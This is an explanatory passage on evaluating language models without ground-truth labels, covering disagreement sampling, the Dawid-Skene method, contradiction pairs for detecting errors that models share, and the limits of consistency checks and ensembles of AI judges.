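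If someone can label a few hard cases, they can compare two models most efficiently by labelling only questions on which the models disagree. Suppose the models disagree on 10% of questions, and the better model is right on 60% of those while the other is right on the remaining 40%. Their accuracies then differ by two points. Labelling 67 of the disagreements identifies the better model about 95% of the time, whereas a random sample would need about 670 labels to include that many disagreements. Labelling only disagreements does not show whether either model is accurate.

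### Estimating accuracy without labels

Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates each judge's error rate from the pattern of agreement among judges. It assumes that judges err independently given the true answer, so when they share errors, its estimated error rates are too low, as in the last column of the first table. Gorbett and colleagues used the method to estimate an upper limit on shared errors, but on film reviews this limit was usually below the true rate. Kohli found that this and other ways of weighting votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

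Contradictions can prove that two models share a mistake, without assuming independence. Gorbett and colleagues paired claims of which exactly one is true, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models both accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, so researchers can count these shared mistakes without knowing which claim is false.

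Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false, and both accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In six of those pairs, both also accept the true claim. These contradictions show that the shared error rate is at least 6%. In the other four pairs, at least one model accepts only the false claim, so its answer looks like a confident, correct one.

No further analysis of the unlabelled answers can identify the cases in which both models accept only the false claim. Gorbett and colleagues proved this by swapping which claim in a pair is true, which turns agreement on the truth into a shared error without changing any answer. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for judges that give numerical scores. Averaging does not remove an error that all the judges share, and neither the scores nor the disagreement between judges can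 reveal it without an outside reference or further assumptions.

In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, contradictions exposed 71% to 98% of the errors that two models shared, depending on the dataset. But the models tended to answer "yes", which makes them contradict themselves more often, and correcting for this lowered the range to 30% to 78%. On three of the datasets, after the same correction, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, while contradictions certified an error rate of only 2% to 11%. The certified rate was even lower for probes trained on both claims in each pair, because these probes rarely contradict themselves. CCS would have the same problem, since its loss penalises contradictions directly. Training for consistency removes the evidence that a consistency check relies on, which makes silent failure more likely.

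A model's confidence can help decide which agreed answers to check first. Gorbett and colleagues ranked jointly accepted claims by how close the less certain probe was to changing its verdict. With one type of probe, this gave a false claim a higher suspicion score than a true one 77% of the time, though the probes had needed true labels. A detector trained on labelled examples of shared errors reached 82% with another type of probe. On datasets not used in training, performance fell to between 64% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

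Someone who can verify a few answers should therefore include some on which the models agree. If 10% of the agreed answers are wrong, checking 30 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one error. This works only if the checker doesn't share the models' mistake, and models trained on human writing may well have learned it from people.
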